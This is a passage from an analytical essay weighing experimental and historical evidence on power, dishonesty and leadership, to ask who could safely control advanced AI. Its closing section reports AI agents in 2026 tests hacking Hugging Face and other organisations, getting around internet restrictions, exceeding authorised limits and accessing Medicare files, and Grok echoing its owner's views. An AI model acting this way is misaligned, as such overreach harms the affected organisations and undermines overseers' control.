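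Letting voters see how much each nominee had spent seemed to help. Each extra 10 points of spending then reduced a nominee's chance of election by about 2.5 percentage points, and the average loss to voters from adverse selection fell from 10.4 points to 0.6. But some of the differences between the two versions of the game were not statistically significant, so the evidence that publishing spending solves the problem is weaker than the evidence that untrustworthy people spend more to run.

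### Whom voters choose

Janezic and Gallego (2020), in *Eliciting preferences for truth-telling in a survey of politicians*, offered 816 Spanish mayors a personalised report on the results of a survey, but only if the mayor flipped a coin and said it had landed heads. Far more than half reported heads, which means that many lied. Mayors from the two major parties lied more, and men and women lied equally often. Mayors who reported tails were less likely to be re-elected, and Janezic and Gallego suggest that dishonesty may help politicians stay in office.

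The re-election result is fragile. Mayors who reported heads were about 8 percentage points more likely to be re-elected, but this comparison includes mayors who didn't stand again. A reanalysis of the 627 who did stand found a gap of 6 points with a standard error of 4, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to 14 points.

Comparing mayors by the coin flip they reported also understates any real difference between those who are willing to lie and those who aren't, because many who reported heads were telling the truth. Suppose that 70 out of 100 mayors report heads. About 20 of the 50 who got tails must have lied, so about 40% of all mayors are willing to lie. These mayors report heads however the coin lands, so they make up 40 of the 70 who reported heads and none of the 30 who reported tails. A 6-point gap between the two reported groups would then mean a gap of about 10 points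 between mayors who are willing to lie and those who aren't. The margin of error grows in the same proportion, so the larger estimate is no more certain.

Lying and re-election could also go together even if dishonesty wins no votes. A mayor who plans to campaign hard for another term has more use for the survey report, and so has more reason to lie to get it.

Catching a politician in a lie may do little to turn voters against a power grab. *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* describes four experiments that asked people about a fictional politician. In all four, people were less tolerant of his attempts to incite the public when he was lying, but whether he lied accounted for only about 1% to 6% of the variation in their answers. His lying made them less tolerant of his attempts to expand his own power in only one of the four.

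Voters may also prefer forceful leaders when times are bad. Kakkar and Sivanathan (2017), in *When the appeal of a dominant leader is greater than a prestige leader*, distinguish dominant leaders, who are assertive and controlling, from prestige leaders, whom people respect for their skill and knowledge. Across three studies of more than 140,000 people in 69 countries, support for dominant leaders was higher where poverty, unemployment and the share of empty homes were higher. Feeling little control over one's own life seemed to account for part of the link. In Scientific American, they report that support for dominant leaders also rose within countries over time as unemployment rose.

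Comparisons like these can't rule out other causes, and a dominant person isn't necessarily a callous one. Most of the answers came from a World Values Survey question about a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament and elections. Someone who approves of that may want fewer checks on government, which is hardly more reassuring, and have no particular view of the leader's character. Elections screen out callous candidates only if voters want caring leaders, and voters apparently want them less when they're frightened about money. If advanced AI put many people out of work, voters could become more willing to elect a dominant leader just as the office became more dangerous.

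### What power does to people

In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder, Pralong and Antonakis (2015) assigned power at random and let each leader decide how much real money they and their followers would earn. Some options gave the leader more but reduced the group's total, and the researchers counted choosing these as corrupt.

In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders made more corrupt choices when they had more followers or more options to choose from. The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over a series of decisions. Those who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but they too became more corrupt as they continued to exercise power. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high natural levels of testosterone.

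The testosterone result deserves some scepticism because it concerns a combination of two factors in a fairly small sample, and such findings often disappear in larger studies. The finding about honesty matters more here because it suggests that screening out dishonest candidates would delay the problem without removing it. But power in this game also brought larger temptations, so we can't tell whether it changed the leaders' attitude to other people or simply gave them more to gain by behaving badly.

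*Power Changes How the Brain Responds to Others* (Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi, 2014) tested whether feeling powerful changes how people's brains respond to watching someone else act. Each participant first wrote about a time they had power over someone, a time someone had power over them, or something neutral. They then watched someone squeeze a rubber ball. Watching this makes the part of the brain that controls the viewer's own hand slightly more active, an effect called motor resonance. The researchers measured it by sending magnetic pulses to this area and recording how strongly the hand muscles twitched. Participants who had written about having power showed less motor resonance than those who had written about lacking it.

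Motor resonance is neither affective nor cognitive empathy, so popular accounts are wrong to treat this as proof that power destroys empathy. Someone's hand muscles can respond when they watch another person squeeze a ball, even if they don't care what happens to that person. The sample was also small, and the main difference was between power and powerlessness. Part of that difference could be that powerless people pay closer attention to others, as people might when they depend on someone else's mood.

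Van Kleef and co-authors (2008) came closer to measuring affective empathy by having pairs of strangers tell each other about painful experiences. Listeners who generally felt more powerful reported less distress and less compassion. But the researchers measured this sense of power instead of assigning it, so less compassionate people may have come to feel more powerful.

Other experiments suggest that power brings out traits people already have. DeCelles and co-authors (2012) first measured students' moral identity, or how central being a good person is to their self-image. The students wrote about either having power or an ordinary day, then each could take up to 10 points from a shared pool that would run out if everyone took too much. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral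 identity took about 7.5 and students with a strong one took about 5.5. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) had similarly found that people who tend to look after others took on more of a tedious task when they were in charge, while people who tend to keep track of what they give and get left more of it to their partner.

If power corrupts everyone to the same degree, it matters little who gets it, and the only protection is to make sure that nobody has too much. If power instead amplifies character, it matters a great deal who gets it, because small differences between ordinary people could become large differences between rulers. In the DeCelles experiment, people with strong and weak moral identities behaved alike until they thought about power, so someone's record before taking office might be a poor guide to how they would use power.

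### Which findings have held up

Many experiments on power share a weakness. Their participants have no actual power and only write a paragraph about a time when they did. Galinsky and co-authors (2006) used this technique in some of the best-known work on power and perspective-taking. In one experiment, people who had written about having power were more likely to draw a letter E on their foreheads so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers concluded that power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view.

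A much larger project, Many Labs 3 (Ebersole and co-authors, 2016), repeated another experiment from the same article with participants from 20 universities and an online sample. Power had practically no effect. This suggests that a few minutes of writing about power is not a reliable way to find out whether power affects perspective-taking, though it doesn't prove that real power has no effect. Hogeveen and DeCelles both relied on that technique, and nobody has tested either result on a comparable scale.

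Findings on power poses also held up poorly when the experiment was repeated. Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010) reported that standing or sitting expansively for a couple of minutes changed people's hormone levels and made them take more risks. Ranehill and co-authors (2015) repeated the experiment with 200 people, about five times as many as in the original study. Participants said they felt more powerful, but their hormone levels and behaviour did not change.

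Results on understanding other people are also mixed. In four experiments by Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall (2009), people with more power judged others more accurately than people with less. Participants told to lead empathically were more accurate than those told to lead selfishly. The experiments measured cognitive empathy, so powerful people could still care less about others. A ruler who understood people better but cared about them less would be more dangerous than one who had lost interest in them.

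The claim that power reduces empathy is therefore much less secure than its popularity suggests. There is stronger evidence that people who control money take more of it when they have more freedom to do so, because Bendahan and co-authors gave participants actual control and paid them accordingly. I would still most like to see a different team repeat that experiment.

Barfort and colleagues compared their dice-game data with Hanna and Wang's and found that cheating was associated with much the same personal characteristics in both countries, even though its link with career preferences was reversed. Together with the result for absent nurses, this suggests that the games measure a fairly stable kind of dishonesty, which makes the selection experiments better evidence than the power experiments.

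### Choosing leaders by lot

If competition favours the wrong people or makes winners arrogant, a lottery might do better. Berger, Osterloh, Rost and Ehrmann (2020) tested this in *How to Prevent Leadership Hubris?* Hubris here means overconfidence combined with a readiness to use power for oneself. They compared leaders chosen by competition, by lot, and by lot from a shortlist of people who had done well in a competition. Overconfident people who won outright were the most inclined to take advantage of their position. Those chosen partly by lot showed more restraint.

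The combined method is attractive because it keeps some selection for competence, which purely random choice would give up. That loss may matter less than it seems. Haslam and co-authors (1998) found that small groups with randomly chosen leaders did better on a decision-making task than groups that had picked their own. But running a country or a company is harder than a laboratory task, and the leader of a small group can rely on the others to know what to do.

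Drawing leaders at random from a shortlist of the most successful people does little to exclude callous ones. In the earlier example, callousness has a correlation of 0.1 with success. If the most successful person in every 10,000 becomes leader, about 5.4% of leaders are extremely callous. If we instead draw one name from the ten most successful, leaders come from the top 1 in 1,000, and their average callousness falls from 0.40 to 0.34 standard deviations above the public's. The share who are extremely callous falls only to about 4.7%. Choosing at random from the entire public would reduce it to 2.3%.

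Most of the benefit of a shortlist would therefore have to come from humbling the winner, who knows that nine other people could have had the job. The shortlist might also discourage the behaviour that Fehrler and colleagues observed, because spending could buy a place in the draw but not the office. Berger and co-authors measured behaviour shortly after the draw, so their results don't show how long the humility would last. Over the years, a ruler might come to believe that they were destined to win.

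Lotteries have drawbacks that the experiment doesn't measure. Voters can't reward or remove a leader chosen by lottery, and many would not accept one as legitimate. A lottery is easier to defend as a way to choose the people who oversee leaders. For example, if a body must approve dangerous uses of AI, companies and governments could choose its members at random from a pool of qualified people. This would make it harder for a president or chief executive to fill the body with friends.

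### From a laboratory to unchecked control

Participants in Konstanz earned an average of 22 euros for about 100 minutes. They knew that the experiment would end, that researchers would see their decisions, and that nobody could get seriously hurt. A person with unchecked control of advanced AI would face none of these limits. We could therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger by generalizing from the experiment, since some people who cheat for two euros because it seems harmless might never hurt anyone, and some who behave well when two euros are at stake might behave badly to gain control of a country.

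Experiments also can't give anyone secure power. Someone made leader in a laboratory loses the position within the hour, and real leaders can lose theirs at the next election or board meeting. Fast and Chen (2009) found that people with power became aggressive mainly when they felt incompetent, and that boosting their sense of self-worth removed the effect. This lends some support to the idea that secure power would make rulers kinder, since some cruelty may come from feeling threatened. But nobody in the study was safe from removal, and a ruler whom nobody can remove may still feel inadequate.

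None of these experiments compares politicians with company founders. The Danish study comes closest because its students were choosing between government and business. The more dishonest students preferred business in Denmark but government in India. Both studies were about ordinary careers, so they are weak evidence about presidents and founders, but they do count against the claim that public office attracts worse people everywhere.

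Research on bankers suggests that comparing whole sectors may be the wrong approach. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) asked 128 employees of a large international bank to flip coins in private and report their winnings. Those who were first asked about their work claimed to win about 58% of the time, compared with 52% for those asked about their free time, suggesting that banking culture makes people dishonest. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with several hundred bankers in the Middle East and Asia-Pacific and found no significant effect. If banks differ that much, AI companies and governments probably do too, and the culture of a particular company or cabinet could matter more than whether its leader went into business or politics.

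## The historical record of rulers and of companies that governed

Experiments on power last an hour or two, with a few euros at stake. Rulers have held enormous power for decades, and some killed millions of people. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, base their proposal to screen leaders largely on this record. They argue that dictators with strong dark-tetrad traits took part in several of the worst atrocities in history, and that similar people could do even more harm with transformative AI.

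### Dictators with dark traits

Althaus and Baumann's main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin turned on old friends and gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners. According to one biography, Mao enjoyed watching torture and acting out what the victims had gone through. Hitler ordered a film of the hanging of the men who had tried to kill him in 1944, and his minister Albert Speer said Hitler watched it again and again. All three built personality cults, which Althaus and Baumann take as a sign of narcissism. They also list Mussolini, Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot, Ceaușescu, Duvalier, Kim Il-sung and Kim Jong-il.

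Some of this evidence is much better than the rest. Soviet archives contain execution lists that Stalin signed. The story about Mao comes from a book by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, which many specialists have criticised for its use of sources. Speer spent years after the war playing down his own guilt, so he had a motive to make Hitler look uniquely monstrous. A personality cult doesn't prove that a ruler is vain, because a calculating ruler with no great opinion of himself might build one to force everyone to display loyalty in public.

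Even so, these men were clearly ruthless. It is harder to tell whether ruthlessness predicts catastrophe, because people who judge a dead ruler's character already know what he did, as do the experts who rate presidents. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge this problem, and suspect that historians see more signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good.

In principle, hindsight could create the whole pattern. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 autocrats are ruthless and that ruthlessness makes no difference, so 2% of each group cause a catastrophe. That gives 2 catastrophes under ruthless rulers and 18 under the others. Suppose also that historians describe all 20 of these rulers as ruthless, but notice ruthlessness in only half of the 98 ruthless rulers who caused no catastrophe. Historians would then describe 69 rulers as ruthless (20 + 49), of whom 29%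 caused a catastrophe, compared with none of the other 931.

Real historians aren't that careless, and a signed execution list is evidence of ruthlessness whatever else happened. But nobody has counted the ruthless rulers who did little harm, and the size of the risk depends on that count. Even if all 20 catastrophes happened under ruthless rulers, the chance that a ruthless ruler causes one would be 20% if there were 100 such rulers and 4% if there were 500.

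Althaus and Baumann name autocrats who did more good and seem to have had kinder personalities, including Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew, Gorbachev and Marcus Aurelius. Hindsight could also have strongly influenced these judgements. Lee held opponents for years without trial, and Atatürk's government killed thousands of people when it crushed resistance in the Kurdish region of Dersim in 1937 and 1938. If either man's country had later collapsed, biographers might have concluded that he too had a dark personality.

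A better test would give raters only what people knew about each autocrat before he took power, and then compare the ratings with what happened, though raters might have little to work with. Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements, and Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. Althaus and Baumann plausibly argue from these examples that people are bad at detecting malevolence, but statesmen also praise their allies for diplomatic reasons.

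### Ideology and institutions as rival causes

Ideology is a serious rival explanation for the same atrocities. Althaus and Baumann concede that fascism, violent communism and religious fundamentalism have probably affected history much more than any leader's personality. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* guesses that removing fanaticism would have prevented or reduced eight of the ten worst recent atrocities. It is hard to explain the Holocaust without antisemitism, or the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward without the belief that collective farming would produce abundance.

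Althaus and Baumann reply that the two causes overlap. People with dark traits are more likely to support political violence and join extremist movements, and leaders can interpret most ideologies in very different ways. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism but did far less harm.

Comparing Stalin with Khrushchev is useful because the ruling party and its official doctrine stayed much the same under both. But the constraints on the leader changed along with the leader. After Stalin died in 1953, his colleagues had the head of the secret police shot and put the police under the party's control, since none of them wanted to live under another Stalin. In 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues removed him, and he retired to a house outside Moscow. Khrushchev may have been a kinder man than Stalin, but he also never had the power to kill the people who could dismiss him.

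If ideology matters most, a person's empathy is a poor guide to how they would use advanced AI, because a fanatic can be affectionate, honest and personally modest. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the worst futures may come from fanatics who misuse AI that obeys them. That danger applies to company founders with grand theories about the future as well as to politicians.

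### Leaders who died in office

Testing whether individual leaders matter is difficult because countries often change leaders when things are going badly, so an improvement under the next leader might have happened anyway. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths is more or less random with respect to the country's economy.

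They found 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 with enough data, and compared economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after it. If leaders didn't matter, growth would change at these moments no more than it usually does. In fact, the variance of the changes was 31% higher than normal. To see how much of a difference in leaders this implies, take the excess variance (0.31), multiply it by the square of the usual year-to-year variation in growth (6 percentage points) and divide by the five years:

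√(0.31 × 6² ÷ 5) ≈ 1.5

A leader who is one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. (This assumes that successive leaders are no more alike than any two leaders picked at random.)

The effect came from autocracies. The excess variance was 62% for the 29 autocrats and zero for the 22 democratic leaders. The autocrats' figure implies an effect of 2.1 percentage points of growth a year, enough to make a country about a third richer after fifteen years. Among the autocrats, the effect was very strong for the nine who ruled without political parties, but Jones and Olken could not detect one for the fifteen whose countries had parties. The effect was also much stronger in autocracies without a legislature.

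Growth was about as likely to fall after a ruler's death as to rise. China's economy grew 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after him, but other countries lost a good ruler and got a worse one. Constraints therefore limit good leaders as well as bad ones. Jones and Olken write that democratic institutions might have prevented Robert Mugabe's disastrous policies in Zimbabwe but might also have blocked Lee Kuan Yew's successful ones in Singapore.

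These results are the best reason to worry more about constraints on leaders than about their character. Democratic leaders presumably differ in ability and kindness, but the differences seem to have little effect on growth when courts, parties and legislatures limit what a leader can do. If a leader had unchecked control, the differences would matter more than they ever have. Nobody could then correct a bad choice of leader, so it is safer to avoid creating that situation than to rely on choosing well.

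Another possible explanation for the result in democracies is that the new leaders were too similar to the old ones for the test to detect an effect, since a deputy from the same party usually replaces a president who dies. Growth is also a poor measure of cruelty. Jones and Olken found no change in armed conflict after leaders died, but conflicts are rare enough that they could easily have missed a change.

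One of their minor findings bears on whether power corrupts. How long a leader had ruled did not predict how growth changed after the leader's death. If rulers got steadily worse at running an economy, growth should have improved most after the deaths of the longest-serving ones.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a different method that also works for companies. They measured how closely a country's or company's results followed its changes of leader, then shuffled the order of the leaders thousands of times and measured again after each shuffle. If the real order fits the results much better than most shuffled ones, leaders probably matter. They found clear effects for national leaders, especially outside democracies, but little evidence that chief executives affect their companies' performance.

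That fits the argument about constraints, since most chief executives answer to a board and face competitors. A chief executive who escaped those constraints might still do harm. Company performance also doesn't measure harm to people who aren't shareholders.

*Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) found that it is hard to tell which rulers improved even economic growth, so their records are little help in deciding what kind of ruler to trust. Only about 45 of 650 leaders had an effect on growth that was statistically distinguishable from zero. Average growth during a leader's time in office was a worse guide to the leader's contribution than assuming that all leaders are the same. Autocrats seem to vary more in quality than democratic leaders, but growth in autocracies is so erratic that it is no easier to tell which autocrats made a difference.

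### The East India Company in Bengal

Some companies have governed countries, though the usual comparison between political rulers and executives of ordinary businesses leaves them out. The most important was the East India Company, a London trading company with its own army. In 1765 the defeated Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Local officials still did most of the governing, so the Company had a country's revenue without much responsibility for its people.

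The rains failed soon afterwards, and famine killed an enormous number of people in 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, thought a third of the population, as many as ten million people, had died, though some modern historians think the toll was far lower. The Company cut taxes only slightly. Hastings reported to London that the Company had collected more in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine, and admitted that collectors had used violence to keep the total up.

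No single ruthless person ran the East India Company. Shareholders in London elected its 24 directors every year, an internal check that a modern founder with a majority of the votes doesn't face. Shareholders wanted dividends and directors wanted the shareholders' votes, so the check worked reasonably well for shareholders, but people in Bengal had no way to influence either group. Spreading the ownership of AI companies more widely, as Bostrom suggests, might make one person's dictatorship less likely but still not protect anyone without shares.

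The British government was complicit in the East India Company's rule. From 1767 the Company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. When the Company ran out of money, Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and passed an act that created a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta and banned officials from taking gifts. A second act, in 1784, had ministers supervise the Company's political decisions. Parliament ended most of the Company's trading monopoly in India in 1813 and the rest of its trade in 1833, which left it as something like a contractor that governed India for the state. After the great rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over completely in 1858.

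Famines continued under the Crown. About a million people died in Orissa in 1866, at least five million across southern and western India between 1876 and 1878, and millions more around the end of the century. Two or three million died in Bengal in 1943.

The career of one official, Sir Richard Temple, suggests why the change of ruler made so little difference. When crops failed in Bihar in 1873 and 1874, he helped to run a relief effort that imported huge quantities of rice from Burma, and very few people died. His superiors and the British press attacked him for wasting money. In 1877 the viceroy sent him to Madras with instructions to economise, and he cut the food ration for people on relief works so severely that doctors protested. Temple's personality had presumably changed little, but he had learned what his superiors would reward.

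The state did bring some improvements. A minister in London now had to answer to Parliament for India, and in the 1880s the government drew up rules for detecting famines early and providing relief. But Parliament answered to British voters, who did not suffer when it neglected Indians. India has had severe droughts since independence in 1947, but no famine on the scale of those under British rule. Of the transfers of power, the one to Indians who could vote their rulers out seems to have helped most, although better transport and higher crop yields also helped.

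### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II, king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909, personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. The territory was about 75 times the size of Belgium. *The king's most eloquent campaigner* (Vandersmissen, 2011) describes how a project that Leopold presented as philanthropic became a state while European powers competed for African land. Nobody who accepted his humanitarian promises had a practical way to enforce them.

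King Leopold II's officials in the Congo Free State claimed most of the land and forced villagers to collect wild rubber. Soldiers took women hostage until the men delivered their quota, burned villages that resisted, and cut off hands to prove that they hadn't wasted bullets. Many agents earned bonuses for the rubber they sent back. There was no census, so estimates of the deaths from violence, hunger and disease range from about one million to more than ten million.

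Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, treats Leopold's rule as a natural experiment because he ruled Belgium and the Congo at the same time. Living conditions improved in Belgium, where he needed broad support, but he ran a brutal tyranny in the Congo, where he depended on very few people. Selectorate theory predicts this difference, and Bueno de Mesquita prefers it to the explanation that Leopold was simply a racist. The Globalist's *Dateline Congo* adds the example of Mobutu Sese Seko, a dictator who bankrupted the Congo and stole billions between 1965 and 1997.

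Mobutu's rule makes it hard to believe that racism was the whole explanation, but racism probably explains why so many Europeans tolerated the system for so long. Leopold also deserves less credit for Belgium than the comparison implies. As a constitutional king, he couldn't act without his ministers' signatures, and elected politicians made most of the policies that improved Belgians' lives. We know that constraint made his behaviour matter much less, but not that he behaved well under it. The effect of constraint is the more useful finding for anyone worried about unchecked control.

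Leopold also inherited his throne, and Althaus and Baumann point out that hereditary rulers should be about as likely to be malevolent as anyone else. One of history's most notorious rulers therefore reached the throne without the competition that supposedly favours ruthless people. But he went to great lengths to acquire a colony, and most of Europe's monarchs never tried to own one, so ambition may still have determined which of them came to rule one.

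Checks from outside the Congo finally stopped Leopold. Missionaries published photographs of mutilated people, a British consul investigated, and the journalist E. D. Morel organised an international campaign. Leopold controlled neither the British press nor the Belgian parliament, which voted to annex the Congo in 1908, more than ten years after the first public reports of atrocities.

According to The Globalist, the ministers who took over governed badly but were a significant improvement on Leopold. The hostage-taking and rubber quotas gradually ended, but forced labour continued in other forms and the Congolese still had no vote. State control therefore seems to have helped more in the Congo than in India. One reason may be that foreign governments were watching the Congo closely because Leopold's rule was so extreme and recent, whereas by 1858 the British government had already supervised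 the East India Company for over seventy years.

### Nuclear weapons

People who want governments to control advanced AI can point to nuclear weapons, the clearest case of a decisive technology that states have kept for themselves. Private companies such as DuPont built much of the American bomb programme under contract, but they never decided how to use the weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the programme from the army to a civilian commission. The armed forces asked for custody of the bombs in 1948, and President Truman refused. During the 1950s, presidents gave the forces most of the bombs so that they could use them quickly, but kept the power to order their use.

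Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, even during the four years when only the United States had them. The United States didn't try to disarm everyone else in those years, which is mildly reassuring about how a state with sole access to a powerful technology might behave. But it had only about 13 bombs in 1947, far too few to defeat the Soviet Union quickly, so it gave up less by holding back than its monopoly suggests.

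Three of the ten dictators whom Althaus and Baumann name, Stalin, Mao and Kim Jong-il, had nuclear weapons in their last years and never used them. The only leader who has used them is Truman, the president of a democracy, when no enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons. This suggests that fear of retaliation restrained the dictators when their consciences would not have, not that Truman was worse than they were. Fear can't be the whole explanation, because Truman didn't use nuclear weapons in Korea, where the United States still had an overwhelming advantage.

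Eighty-one years without the use of nuclear weapons in war is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of getting through 81 years without their use would be 44% (0.99⁸¹). At 3.6% a year it would be 5%, so a risk that high is unlikely but possible. At that rate, the chance of at least one use over the next thirty years would be about two in three.

Several near misses support the higher figures. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to explode. By some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, until another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov,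 correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

In two of these cases, the world relied on the judgement of someone well below the head of state. States have kept nuclear weapons unused partly because leaders depended on people like Arkhipov to launch them. An obedient AI in those jobs might spot a false alarm more reliably than a tired officer, but it would not argue with its commander unless designed to.

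Nuclear weapons also lack the ability that makes AI dangerous in a ruler's hands, which is to replace people who can refuse to cooperate. A leader who can destroy a city with them still needs people to police it, collect its taxes and serve as its officials. The nuclear record is therefore evidence about whether states can keep a technology out of private hands and avoid its worst uses, but it provides little evidence about what a head of state would do after no longer needing anyone else.

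### Counting so few cases

Bengal and the Congo are famous because they were catastrophes, so we can't use them to estimate how often private rule goes badly. Even if they were a random sample, two disasters out of two would be compatible with a true rate as low as 22%, at which both cases would go badly about 5% of the time. The Hudson's Bay Company held a huge part of what is now Canada for two centuries and did no harm on a comparable scale. It had a strong reason not to drive away the Indigenous hunters who brought it furs, whereas the East India Company needed taxes from Bengal and could collect them by force.

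Total deaths are no better a basis for comparison. Political leaders have killed far more people than companies have, but they have also governed nearly everyone for nearly all of history. The famine under Mao killed roughly 30 million of about 650 million people, around 5%. If Hastings was right, the Bengal famine under company rule was much deadlier in proportion, killing about a third of the population, although drought caused more of that disaster than it did of Mao's. A modern low estimate of one or two million deaths would put Bengal's share at about the same level as China's.

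Rulers and companies also chose different territories in different centuries, and none of them had a technology that could replace their soldiers. So the record can't establish whether a president or a founder would be the worse steward of transformative AI, but individual cases can still refute general claims. The Congo is a counterexample to the claim that only people who fight their way to the top of politics become tyrants, and Bengal to the claim that a company with a functioning board and elected directors will treat the people under its power decently. India after 1858 suggests that nationalizing AI companies might not solve the problem, because a state can be accountable to its own voters and still let millions of other people starve.

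## What governments and AI companies have done with their power over AI since 2023

AI has not yet given anyone the kind of power that Leopold II and the East India Company had over people who could not remove them. But since 2023 the people who run AI companies and governments have often had to choose between safety, money and control. A court, a board or a competitor usually constrained them, so their choices are weak evidence of how they would behave without limits, but good evidence of which limits work. Most of the well-documented episodes are American, and much of what we know about motives comes from the people involved.

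### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

OpenAI started as a nonprofit. When it later created a business to raise money, it left the nonprofit's board in charge, so the directors could dismiss the chief executive even if investors lost a lot of money as a result. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

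Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

Helen Toner, one of those three, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and had not told it in advance about the release of ChatGPT. The new board hired a law firm to review his removal. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The summary also said that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. OpenAI did not publish the full review,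 so outsiders can't check how well it supports these conclusions.

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to replace Altman, but they needed people who would work for his successor. In selectorate theory's terms, Altman's winning coalition turned out to be the staff and Microsoft. The employees protected him from the board, although people often expect employees to restrain a chief executive.

Obedient AI could have changed the result, depending on whom it obeyed. If AI systems had done the employees' work and followed whoever legally ran the company, the employees' threat to leave would have had no force and the board would probably have won. If the systems had been loyal to Altman personally, he could have ignored the board.

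OpenAI had also required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Vox reported this in May 2024, and Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to take back shares. Bad publicity and anger among staff led OpenAI to end the practice within days, and it released former employees from the promise.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, because the company wanted to raise money on ordinary terms. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had legal authority over the nonprofit's assets. After discussions with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

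OpenAI's restructuring, completed in October 2025, gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company's shares and the right to appoint and remove its directors. The nonprofit's safety committee can also block a model's release. But nearly all the same people sat on both boards at the time, so it seems less likely that one would overrule the other. The safeguard is also limited because, as OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023, a board that fires a popular chief executive still needs the staff to stay.

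State officials therefore preserved a legal check that OpenAI's leaders had planned to remove. Altman still ran the company in the autumn of 2026.

### Safety promises when rivals are close

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready for them. It removed this pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company would let less careful ones set the pace of AI development. The pledge was voluntary, so nobody could stop Anthropic from changing it.

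This reasoning makes sense for a single company but works badly if every company adopts it. At most one company can have a significant lead, so at most one would have to pause at any given time. In a close race, no company would have to pause, even though that is when they have the strongest incentive to neglect safety.

A few months later, Anthropic and OpenAI did pause some of their work. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

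In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. After another agent got around internet restrictions in September, OpenAI said it would pause most remaining work in which its most capable models use tools. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

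Altman said that slowing down would be worth it and that competition did not justify recklessness, according to CityNews' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026). WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, telling company leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. He added that they faced enormous legal liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

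Sacks is right that the companies didn't need permission, and fear of lawsuits probably influenced them. Concern for safety would have led to the same decisions, so we can't tell from the pauses how much anyone cared about safety. The pauses do show that a company will sometimes accept a delay while its competitors keep working. But they followed embarrassing incidents, and each company decided for itself what to pause and for how long.

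Altman also said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 over safety concerns. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, about two months after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking companies and governments to slow down. According to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, no company had ever raised more money in a listing. The listing may be consistent with the essay, because Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down together. But Anthropic now has many more shareholders who will lose money if it slows down alone.

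Companies also decide when governments find out about their mistakes. OpenAI was late in telling Australia that one of its agents had gained access to files belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A government can't protect records or warn patients until it knows about the access. In another case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Neither accident required a malicious executive, and any company embarrassed by an accident has a reason to delay reporting it.

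### Whose opinions an AI system gives

In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as abortion or the war in Gaza. The programmer Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and found that it had looked up Musk's posts on the conflict.

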